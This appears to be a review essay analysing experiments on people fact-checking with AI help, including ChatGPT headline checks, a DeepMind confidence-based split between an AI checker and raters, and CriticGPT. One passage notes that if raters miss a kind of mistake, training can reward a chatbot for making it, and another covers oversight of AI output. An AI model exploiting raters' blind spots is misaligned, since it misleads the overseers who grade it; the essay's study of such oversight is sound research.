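In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that evidence without a verdict also did best with paid raters at Google DeepMind. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. The problem extends beyond fact-checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks in six fields. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even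 when their overall accuracy rose.

### What people find useful

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. For each of eight news items, participants gave their own rating, then saw an AI system's rating and could revise theirs. One version of the system showed only the rating. Another also highlighted emotional language and passages worth checking, and gave a readability score. The third added a written explanation.

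The researchers simulated the AI system. They set its ratings and prepared its explanations from human-written material, including articles by the fact-checking site Snopes, so the explanations were probably better than most tools could have produced. They deliberately gave two of the eight items the wrong rating, which fixed the system's accuracy at 75 per cent.

| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
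| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

Crowd workers were more accurate with the system's help than either they or the system had been alone. This result, called complementarity, does not seem to have occurred in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the design made it easier to achieve. For the two wrong ratings, the researchers chose clearly true or clearly fake items so that people could spot the mistake. Real tools tend to fail on claims that people also find hard, as ChatGPT did. Some of the nine-point gain may also come from looking at each item a second time, because no group revised its ratings without the system.

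Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowd workers almost to the level of journalists, because the two groups did not differ significantly when both had explanations. But the groups also did not differ significantly when both had the rating alone, and no more than ten journalists saw each version, so the tests could have detected only a large difference. A better test would compare crowd workers who had explanations with crowd workers who did not, instead of comparing crowd workers with journalists within each version.

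The results for perceived usefulness are much clearer. Crowd workers found the system more useful, easier to understand and more trustworthy with highlighting or a written explanation than with a bare rating. Journalists also found it more useful, but their accuracy hardly changed. The gap between ratings and accuracy was wider in Irons and colleagues' study. Participants rated the explanations as more useful than the full article, by 4.5 to 4.1 out of 5, but caught far fewer errors with them. Those given explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, although all three groups were checking answers from the same set.

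Users will therefore say they like the explanations when a developer asks, whether or not the explanations help. They can tell that a paragraph was clear and saved them effort, but not how many mistakes it led them to accept, because they would not have accepted a mistake they noticed.

On the two items with wrong ratings, crowd workers and journalists both became less accurate after seeing the system's rating, but journalists followed it less. The paper attributes this blind trust to written explanations in particular, but it reports comparisons between kinds of news item, not between versions of the system.

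*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment as the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm the result. Both papers report recruiting 600 people and excluding 167, and their test statistics for usefulness and clarity are identical. The later paper includes journalists among its 406 participants, whereas the earlier one counts 27 journalists in addition to the 406. *Beyond Transparency* concludes more cautiously that explanations make a system seem clearer and more useful but do not consistently improve performance. Accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations than without them.

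The later paper also reports participants' answers in their own words. About 69 per cent of the answers about how they judge a news article mentioned the source's reputation. When asked what else they would like to see, participants most often wanted to know more about the source, such as its publisher and a link to the original. Among people who had seen only the rating, 20 per cent asked how the system had arrived at it, compared with 8 per cent of those who had a written explanation.

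### When the evidence is one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) varied only the explanation that participants received. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict and a percentage for how certain the model was. The model was wrong on half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third had no explanation. All participants could open two evidence documents in the same window.

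| Share of verdicts that people used | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Everyone | 73.4% | 35.7% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. The study was large enough to find a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a difference of a few points. All the evidence on wrong verdicts comes from the same four claims.

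Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies of chatbots that link to outside pages, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked the links. Putting the text in the same window probably explains much of the difference, although taking part in a study about fact-checking may also make people more diligent. Explanations replaced some of the reading. Every document was opened by 83 per cent of the participants who had no explanation, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one.

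Some participants used the explanations to check the tool. One wrote that reading them sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. The explanations quoted numbered pieces of evidence, so readers could compare each quotation with the document beside it. Many participants wanted the names of the sources, which the researchers had removed. Some instead treated statistics as a sign of quality, which would make them more likely to trust a misleading source that included statistics.

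Comparing the 35.7 per cent with Si and colleagues' figures does not show that evidence cured over-reliance, because the two experiments asked different questions. Si's participants had to answer "true" or "false". Warren and colleagues had planned to ask the same, but in early trials people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Someone who picks "do more research" avoids a wrong verdict without having to know the right one. When the model is right, that choice delays the verdict but is not exactly a mistake.

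If everyone who chose more research had been forced to answer and had guessed at random, participants would have been correct about 87 per cent of the time when the model was right (73.4 + 26.6 / 2) and about 32 per cent of the time when it was wrong (64.3 / 2). People who had only ChatGPT's explanation scored almost the same, at 87 and 35 per cent. The assumption of random guessing is too pessimistic, since some people had surely seen from the evidence that the model was wrong. But the results are compatible with anything from heavy over-reliance on the model to very little.

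Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show that having it made people more careful. Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI and how often they followed it across all participants, but a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for both to be true, so at least one set of figures must contain an error.

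The finding that explanations did no extra harm may still be right, because the group without an explanation also saw the model's verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people given the explanation saw a verdict, but people given the passages did not. Some of the over-reliance that they attribute to persuasive explanations could therefore come from the "true" or "false" verdict alone.

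## Chatbot fact-checks of political headlines

Many chatbot answers contain no clear verdict. A chatbot asked about a news headline may reply that the story is possible but that it cannot confirm it. Two research teams have measured how right, wrong and unclear answers affect what people believe about political news. The first team found no overall benefit. The second used a much newer model and found that when the chatbot was right, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less. Both teams found that wrong answers misled people.

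### Forty headlines, several scores

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines, 20 true and 20 false, with half favouring each party. One group said whether they believed each headline. A separate group said whether they would consider sharing it, because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

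Each group had four conditions. Control participants saw only the headlines. The rest saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline (the forced condition), could choose to reveal it (the optional condition), or saw a fact-check written by a person.

The researchers had collected ChatGPT's answers in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They asked about each headline once, in everyday language, and three of them then sorted the answers into "true", "unsure" and "false":

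| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT's accuracy on these headlines depends heavily on how "unsure" answers are scored. If they count as mistakes, it labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines correctly but only 15 per cent of the true ones. Overall, it was right on 21 of 40, or 52.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a program that called every headline false. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this overall figure in its reanalysis of the belief data. If the "unsure" answers are left out, accuracy is 84 per cent and the F1 for false headlines is 0.90.

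If unsure verdicts are left out of the accuracy score, a tool can score higher by answering less. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues put the same question to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. It gave an unsure verdict on 31 of the 40 headlines and was right about the other nine, so its accuracy was 100 per cent with the unsure verdicts excluded. When they made it choose between true and false, accuracy was 63 per cent, or 65 per cent if it also had to give reasons.

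Even the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence that the model can check facts. According to the human-written checks, 16 of the 20 false headlines came from sites that publish satire or say they do. A story that Donald Trump threatened to sue the Founding Fathers, for example, can be rejected without evidence. The true headlines all date from August and September 2022, after the model's training data ended, and it could not search the web, so it could only judge whether they sounded plausible. One of its three "true" verdicts was for an article about whether Joe Biden has superfans, and the model answered that Biden does have supporters.

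### No gain in discernment

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed (or would share) minus the share of false ones. In the belief group, discernment was about 39 points without fact-checks. The table shows the changes from the control condition, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.5 (−10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
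| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Human-written | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

The loss in the forced condition could be chance, but a gain of more than about a point in belief discernment is unlikely.

ChatGPT's answers contained useful information, but their value depended on how readers interpreted "unsure". Someone who believed every headline it did not call false would have believed 80 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, a discernment of 70 points. Someone who believed only the headlines it called true would have scored just 15 points, far below people with no help. Of the 15 headlines it marked "unsure", 13 were true, but readers had no way of knowing that.

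The human-written checks had advantages other than being written by people. Each began by stating that the claim was true or false, every verdict was right, and the checks of true headlines described the publisher as reliable. An AI-written check with the same content might have worked as well. The researchers also collected the human-check data at reviewers' request between March and June 2024, about a year after the other data. They therefore did not randomly assign participants between this condition and the control condition, and some participants may have remembered how the stories turned out.

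Even when the fact-checks were always right, discernment reached only about 57 points out of a possible 100. Nearly all of the gain came from belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed.

### Wrong and unsure answers

DeVerna and colleagues then compared the forced and control conditions separately for each kind of answer. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points (interval: 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (1.7 to 16.4). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the first result rests on only four headlines and the second on two.

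Both false headlines on which ChatGPT was "unsure" came from satirical sites. One reported that a Trump voter wanted the restaurant chain Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this, but it was hard to tell without more context. A reader could easily take this reply as cautious confirmation of the headline.

The paper's supplement also estimates the change in belief for all five combinations, adjusted for age and education. Multiplying each change by its share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines gives its contribution to discernment:

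| Headline and answer | Headlines | Change in belief | Contribution to discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 40 | | −4.5 |

The largest contribution comes from the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false. Belief in them rose by 2.9 points, with a margin of error of about six, so there may have been no real rise, but the correct verdicts clearly did not reduce belief by much. ChatGPT's best benchmark score, 90 per cent on false headlines, is based on these same verdicts, which had no measurable benefit for readers.

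Perhaps the people who still believed satire were hard to persuade, since the human-written checks did not persuade them either. Some participants may also have skimmed the answers. In the belief group, the researchers excluded the 54 to 67 per cent of people in each condition who failed an attention check, but those who passed may still have read less carefully towards the end of the 40 headlines.

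In the sharing group, willingness to share rose by 11.1 points for true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed (4.0 to 18.1) and by 9.8 points for false headlines on which it gave an uncertain verdict (2.3 to 17.3).

### Why the opt-in figures are not effects

In the paper's optional condition, people chose whether to see ChatGPT's answer about a headline. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people were 29 points more likely to believe the headline if they looked at the answer than if they did not (20.8 to 37.9). This difference alone does not show that the fact-checks backfired, because people chose which answers to see.

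However, participants chose which answers to see. They may have looked up headlines they already found believable, hoping for confirmation. About half the participants viewed an average of 37 answers each, while the rest viewed seven or eight. The people who looked up nearly everything may also have been more trusting in general.

The rest of the data make a large backfire effect implausible. People in the belief group viewed 54 per cent of the answers. If viewing an answer raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, average belief in false headlines should have been about 16 points higher in the optional condition than in the control condition. It was half a point higher, with a margin of error of about six points. Nearly all of the 29-point gap must therefore reflect which people chose to view answers, and for which headlines. DeVerna and colleagues also say that this comparison cannot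 identify causal effects.

### A newer chatbot with live search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, let people question a working chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, searched the web, and began its first answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", followed by a short explanation with sources. Across two experiments, 705 people in the United States each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline, and then rated the headline again.

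The chatbot had two versions, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, which differed in their instructions and in the news outlets they could search. The 412 people in the first experiment used each version for four headlines. The 293 people in the second chose one version and used it throughout. The chatbot correctly judged 85 to 91 per cent of false headlines and 80 to 91 per cent of true ones, depending on the version and the experiment.

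These rates probably overstate how well the chatbot would do on a new rumour, because it could often find a published fact-check of the headline it was given. The researchers took all the false headlines and 38 per cent of the true ones from fact-checking organisations, and told the chatbot to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

The table shows the average change in trust and the effect size, measured by Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly drawn rating from after the chat is higher than one from before, minus the probability that it is lower. The table omits the sign, so values range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the two sets of ratings).

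| Headline and verdict | Change, first experiment | Change, second experiment | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| True, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 | 0.37 and 0.41 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0.19 and 0.14 |
| False, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 | |

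For true headlines, a wrong verdict influenced people about as much as a right one. For false headlines, people followed wrong verdicts less, perhaps because some of these stories still seemed doubtful even after the chatbot endorsed them.

The chatbot's verdicts were right much more often than wrong, so their overall effect was probably good. Suppose the chatbot had only the lowest accuracy reported, 80 per cent on true headlines and 85 per cent on false ones, and all its other verdicts were plainly wrong. With the changes in trust from the first experiment, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 ≈ 0.55 points. Trust in false ones would fall by 0.85 × 0.78 − 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.60 points, so the gap between them would widen by more than a point.

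The chatbot's political leaning had little effect on how much participants trusted the headlines. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's leaning (a Cliff's delta of about 0.1), and there was no detectable difference for false headlines. When participants could choose between versions of the chatbot, 89 per cent of liberals and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the one that shared their leaning.

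### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A study that compares each person with themselves can detect fairly small changes with few participants. It also shows the direction of each person's change, which group averages can hide.

He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without help in between, so their study cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of the change may come from the second look or from ratings drifting back towards the middle of the scale. Participants also knew they were rating a headline again because they had just checked it, and may have felt they ought to change their answer.

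None of this easily explains why trust in true headlines rose by about a point when the chatbot called them true and fell by about a point when it called them false, since the effect of a second look alone should not depend on the verdict. But the researchers did not assign verdicts at random, and the true headlines that the chatbot called false may have been odder ones that people would have trusted less on reflection anyway. There may also have been few of them, since the chatbot nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline. To measure the effect of a wrong verdict properly, researchers would have to show different people right and wrong verdicts on the same headline.

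The design also cannot show whether the changes lasted, because the second rating came straight after the chat.

### What could explain the different results

Almost everything differed between the two studies:

| | DeVerna and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 |
| Web search | No | Yes |
| Form | One fixed answer | Conversation |
| Headlines per person | 40 | 8 |
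| Outcome | Belief or sharing, yes or no | Trust, five-point scale |
| Comparison | Between groups | Before and after |

He and colleagues suspect three causes: the older ChatGPT had no search and no instructions for fact-checking, the headlines in the earlier study varied more in age, and its participants saw screenshots instead of chatting. The age of the headlines seems the weakest explanation, because all 20 true headlines were less than six months old when ChatGPT assessed them, much like those in the newer study. The problem was that ChatGPT could not look them up.

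Better accuracy must be part of the explanation, but it does not seem to be enough. If the earlier participants had seen a tool that called 85 per cent of true headlines true and 90 per cent of false ones false, and had reacted to each kind of verdict as they did to ChatGPT's, their belief in true headlines would have risen by 0.85 × 4.8 − 0.15 × 12.0 ≈ 2.3 points. Their belief in false headlines would have risen by 0.90 × 2.9 ≈ 2.6 points, even if the wrong verdicts did not raise it further. Discernment would have stayed about the same. These reactions are imprecise estimates, and people might trust a more accurate tool more. Still, correct "false" verdicts from the newer chatbot lowered trust, while those from the older one did not lower belief.

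The two studies cannot separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of search, because the newer chatbot always had search. In DeVerna and colleagues' later test of 15 models, search improved GPT-4o's verdicts far more than extra reasoning improved those of other models. No users took part in that test.

Conversation may have made people take the answers more seriously. They had to type a question, read a reply and look at sources, for eight headlines instead of 40. But the newer study had no group that read the same replies without a conversation, so any benefit could have come from the sources or the clear verdict at the top.

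The outcome measure could also miss real changes. Someone whose trust falls from three to two on a five-point scale might answer "no" to a yes-or-no question both times. If most people already disbelieved the satirical headlines in the earlier study, a correct verdict of "false" would have made them more certain without changing their answer. Those participants also answered only once, so they had no earlier answer to revise and less reason to feel they should respond to the fact-check.

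The earlier result is not unusual. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, including this one, and found that people were reluctant to change their minds. When an AI system disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. DeVerna noted in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the ChatGPT version was outdated and that interactive settings might give different results.

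One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would show people the same headlines with either the 2023 answers or new ones, as fixed text or in a chat, and ask about belief and trust. Another group would rate the headlines twice without help.

Such an experiment should also vary how the tool expresses doubt. Belief in false headlines rose after ChatGPT answered "unsure", whereas trust in them fell after the newer chatbot answered "unverifiable". The older answers often discussed a story as though it might well be true. "Unverifiable", after a web search, suggests that the chatbot looked for confirmation and found none. That would help readers recognize a hoax but mislead them about a true story that no other outlet has reported yet.

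## Google DeepMind's experiments with human raters

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI checker that judged the sentences on which its confidence was high and sent the rest to paid raters. The combination was more accurate than either the AI or the raters alone, a result called complementarity. The researchers then tried nine ways of helping the raters with their share, and only one produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

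### Why developers want people to check AI output

To train a chatbot on raters' judgements, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. The method depends on raters finding it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warn that as models improve, even experts will no longer be able to tell reliably whether an answer is right. If raters keep missing one kind of mistake, such as an invented detail in a confident paragraph, training can reward the chatbot for making it.

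A cheaper option is to have another AI do the rating. In *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, two former DeepMind researchers who founded a non-profit in 2026 write that most research in this field already uses language models in place of human judges. But Xu, Dahmani and colleagues point out in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that an AI rater may share blind spots with the model it rates. People can therefore be useful even if they make more mistakes than the AI, as long as they make different ones.

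Jain and colleagues gave another reason in a blog post about the DeepMind study. They argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an AI cannot settle what people want without consulting them. One reader replied that if an AI could predict a committee's decision, the committee would not need to meet. That dispute hardly affects fact-checking, because whether phosphorus feeds algae does not depend on anyone's values. For factual claims, the question is whether people catch mistakes that the AI misses, and an experiment can measure that.

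### The sentences and the AI checker

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an invented example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority answer became the reference label. The researchers dropped a sentence if any rater thought it needed no checking.

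The AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on demonstrations by skilled raters. Suppose a sentence says that strawberries provide a significant share of the vitamin C a person needs. The checker splits it into two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of the daily requirement. It searches the web for each claim and selects quotations, for instance that adults need 40 milligrams a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. It then explains what the quotations show about each claim and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

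The researchers measured the checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. They discarded any output that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the checker's answer, and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", for example, the score was 20/33, or about 0.61. The score could not fall below 0.5 because the checker only answered "accurate" or "inaccurate". The confidence scores matched the checker's actual accuracy fairly well.

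### Dividing the sentences by confidence

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited raters through Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The raters completed a short tutorial and a quiz, then judged the sentences using whatever they could find online. Each sentence received an average of 5.32 ratings, and the majority rating determined the verdict.

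The researchers kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold of 0.62, and otherwise used the raters' majority verdict. With 33 usable outputs for a sentence, they would keep the checker's verdict if 21 agreed (0.64) but use the raters' verdict if only 20 did (0.61).

The accuracies in the first row of this table are calculated from the other two rows:

| Checker's confidence | Sentences | AI alone | Human majority | Work divided |
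|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | AI's verdict |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | People's verdict |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they did not need to beat it overall. They only had to beat it on the sentences they received. The gain is the share of sentences that go to people times their advantage on those sentences:

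(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

The paper's appendix gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7 per cent instead of 80.6, without explaining the difference. Both figures are below the AI's, and the gain from dividing the work depends only on the middle row. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the raters, because an answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as a mistake and the checker had no such option.

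The number of misjudged sentences fell from about 236 to about 206. The AI made more than half of its mistakes, roughly 125, on sentences it judged with high confidence, so no person would have seen them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5 per cent.

The improvement was also expensive. The researchers recruited raters for 800 hours of work and received about 10,200 ratings, or nearly five minutes each, including the tutorial. At that pace, the ratings for the 280 sentences took around 117 hours, almost four hours of paid work for every mistake avoided. A developer reusing the labels to train or test many models might accept that cost, but it would make no sense for someone checking a single chatbot answer. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026),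 the modest advantage over AI alone discouraged some members of the DeepMind team. Rishub Jain, who led the research, disagreed and later left to co-found the non-profit.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the result on new sentences would probably be slightly lower than 89.3 per cent. But dividing the work beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so that finding does not depend on the choice of 0.62.

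### Nine kinds of help

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had handed over to them. This was not obvious, because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences.

Jain and colleagues tested ten conditions, each with a separate group of raters. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different combinations of the checker's search results (queries, links and short extracts from the pages), selected evidence, explanation, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. All raters could search the web, and all the groups with help read warnings that the AI's output might mislead them.

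The raters judged 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or less, but the main results concern the same 280 as before. There were too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so these figures are averages for individual raters:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | | |
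| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | | |

(The paper does not state the 45 per cent in its text. It follows from the other two figures in the row, given that the AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the sentences.)

Only search results with selected evidence raised accuracy significantly. The size of the gain is slightly uncertain because the paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy. The text and appendix give 67.3 per cent, which makes the gain six points, while a caption gives 69.3, which would make it four. The lower figure fits the weighted average of the accuracies for right and wrong verdicts (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 ≈ 67.4).

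The evidence for this gain is not strong, whichever baseline is right. If the help had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the baseline. If none of them worked, the probability that at least one would look this good could be nearly one in five. Raters who saw evidence did significantly better than only two of the other eight groups with help, those who saw opposing arguments and those who saw just a verdict and a confidence score. When the researchers offered new groups a bonus for accuracy, the advantage of evidence over no help shrank to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

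The result agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that retrieved passages did less harm than an explanation when ChatGPT was wrong. It also makes sense that selected quotations would help more than search results alone, because raters with only the search results had the same information but had to find the useful sentence themselves.

### Why the explanation and verdicts brought no net gain

Raters who saw the explanation and verdicts did best of all when the AI was right and far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The formula for a tool's effect, p × (a − u) + (1 − p) × (b − v), shows how the two nearly cancelled out:

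evidence, explanation and verdicts: 0.605 × (86 − 71.3) + 0.395 × (45 − 61.5) ≈ 8.9 − 6.5 = 2.4 points

evidence only: 0.605 × (79.3 − 71.3) + 0.395 × (64.0 − 61.5) ≈ 4.8 + 1.0 = 5.8 points

The harm from wrong verdicts is much better established than the benefit of evidence, because a harm that large would almost never arise by chance. Raters followed the wrong verdicts even when they could see the checker's confidence score, which was low for all 280 sentences. The explanation and verdicts also misled raters who could double their pay by getting at least 80 per cent right.

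Showing raters only the evidence may have been harmless because a checker can find the right page and then misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can read it correctly, but one who also sees the checker's explanation has to notice the misreading and overrule it. Jain and colleagues did not test this directly, because they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was good.

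Which form of help works better depends on how often the AI is right. If raters behaved the same way, the explanation and verdicts would lead to more accurate ratings than evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74 per cent of sentences. Dividing the work by confidence gives raters the sentences on which the AI is least reliable, and its accuracy on those is well below that level. In a later experiment on all 1,918 sentences, raters with AI help were more accurate than raters without it but less accurate than the AI itself, so a developer would have gained nothing by asking them about the easy sentences. A developer therefore has to test a form of help on the claims that will reach people, which are different for raters who see only the doubtful cases and readers who ask a chatbot about everything.

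Showing raters two opposing arguments did not measurably improve their accuracy when the AI was right or reduce it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 67.3 to 64.9 per cent, which could be chance. Raters may have ignored the arguments. This version contained twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the model to argue for an assigned side. A shorter debate between models trained for the purpose might do better.

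OpenAI had earlier tested AI help for contractors who review code, using CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT than alone, and that these reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. The contractors started with CriticGPT's finished review and mostly kept or deleted its comments, so the model looked for errors and people removed the false alarms, whereas DeepMind's evidence-only raters had to reach the verdict themselves.

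### When the raters had more practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition and opened it to everyone in their pool, including people who had taken part before. Combining these majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent, the highest in the study.

The evidence probably explains only part of the two-point gain over the earlier 89.3 per cent. If the threshold was still 0.62, the raters' majority must have been right on about 85 per cent of the low-confidence sentences, up from 71.3 per cent in the first experiment. That is more than twice as much as individual raters had improved when given evidence. Practice probably explains much of the remaining improvement.

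A later wave of experiments supports this. It was again open to the whole pool of raters, but this time it included an unaided group. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1 per cent of the time, about as often as the less practised raters had been with evidence.

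| What raters saw in the later wave | Accuracy with the work divided at 0.62 (majority votes) |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with explanation, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made any real difference, and the fullest assistance lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. All four combinations still beat the AI's 87.7 per cent, so dividing the work between the AI and raters still improved accuracy.

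Some of the improvement may not be due to learning. People who were bad at the task or disliked it may have been less likely to come back, and some raters had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Either way, a developer who tested the evidence display on new raters and then kept the same people for months could be paying for a feature that no longer helped them. The AI's explanations might still have taught the raters something, but the study did not test that.

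### Time per sentence

Jain and colleagues compared how long raters took in the ten-condition experiment. Every kind of help made them slower. Raters took longest with search results alone, perhaps because there was so much to read, and evidence also added a lot of time. Displaying the confidence score seems to have slowed them further. The paper charts the times without statistical tests, after removing a few tasks that took more than an hour.

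Retrieved paragraphs saved time for Irons and colleagues' participants because they replaced a full article. DeepMind's raters could search the web in every condition, so the AI's output was extra reading, and the links gave them more pages to open. They also had little reason to hurry, since they were paid by the hour and were instructed to put quality before quantity.

Even in the ten-condition experiment, the evidence probably did not help raters reach more correct verdicts per minute. Accuracy rose from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent, a relative increase of 9 per cent. If raters with evidence took more than 9 per cent longer on each sentence, they reached fewer correct verdicts per minute than raters with no help.

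The number of ratings in each wave cannot be used to compare how fast raters worked, because the researchers trimmed the ratings in the later wave so that every condition, including the one without help, had the same number for each sentence. After trimming, each condition had 3.61 ratings per sentence, about a third fewer than the 5.32 in the first wave, though both figures came from 800 recruited hours.

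### Would it work with other raters and other models?

The raters were crowdworkers who started with no particular skill at fact-checking. Professionals would probably be right more often on the difficult sentences, so handing those sentences to people would be more worthwhile. Professionals might also gain less from the evidence, as the practised raters did.

The reference labels came from only three people per sentence. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. But the labels are likely to be least reliable for sentences on which the AI's 50 attempts disagreed, since some of those sentences may be ambiguous. If crowdworkers and trained raters tend to trust the same websites, they may make the same mistakes, and the scoring would then count the crowdworkers' mistakes as correct answers.

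The study also tested only one AI checker, built on a model from 2024. Jain later led the follow-up by Xu and colleagues, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a wider range of tasks, including factual questions, long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 people answered questions from nine datasets. The researchers used 40 per cent of the questions to choose the confidence thresholds and tested those thresholds on the rest, which avoids the weakness in the DeepMind design. They left out one set of factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3 per cent of them.

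On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the human majority 49.9 per cent. Dividing the questions between the AI and the humans by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

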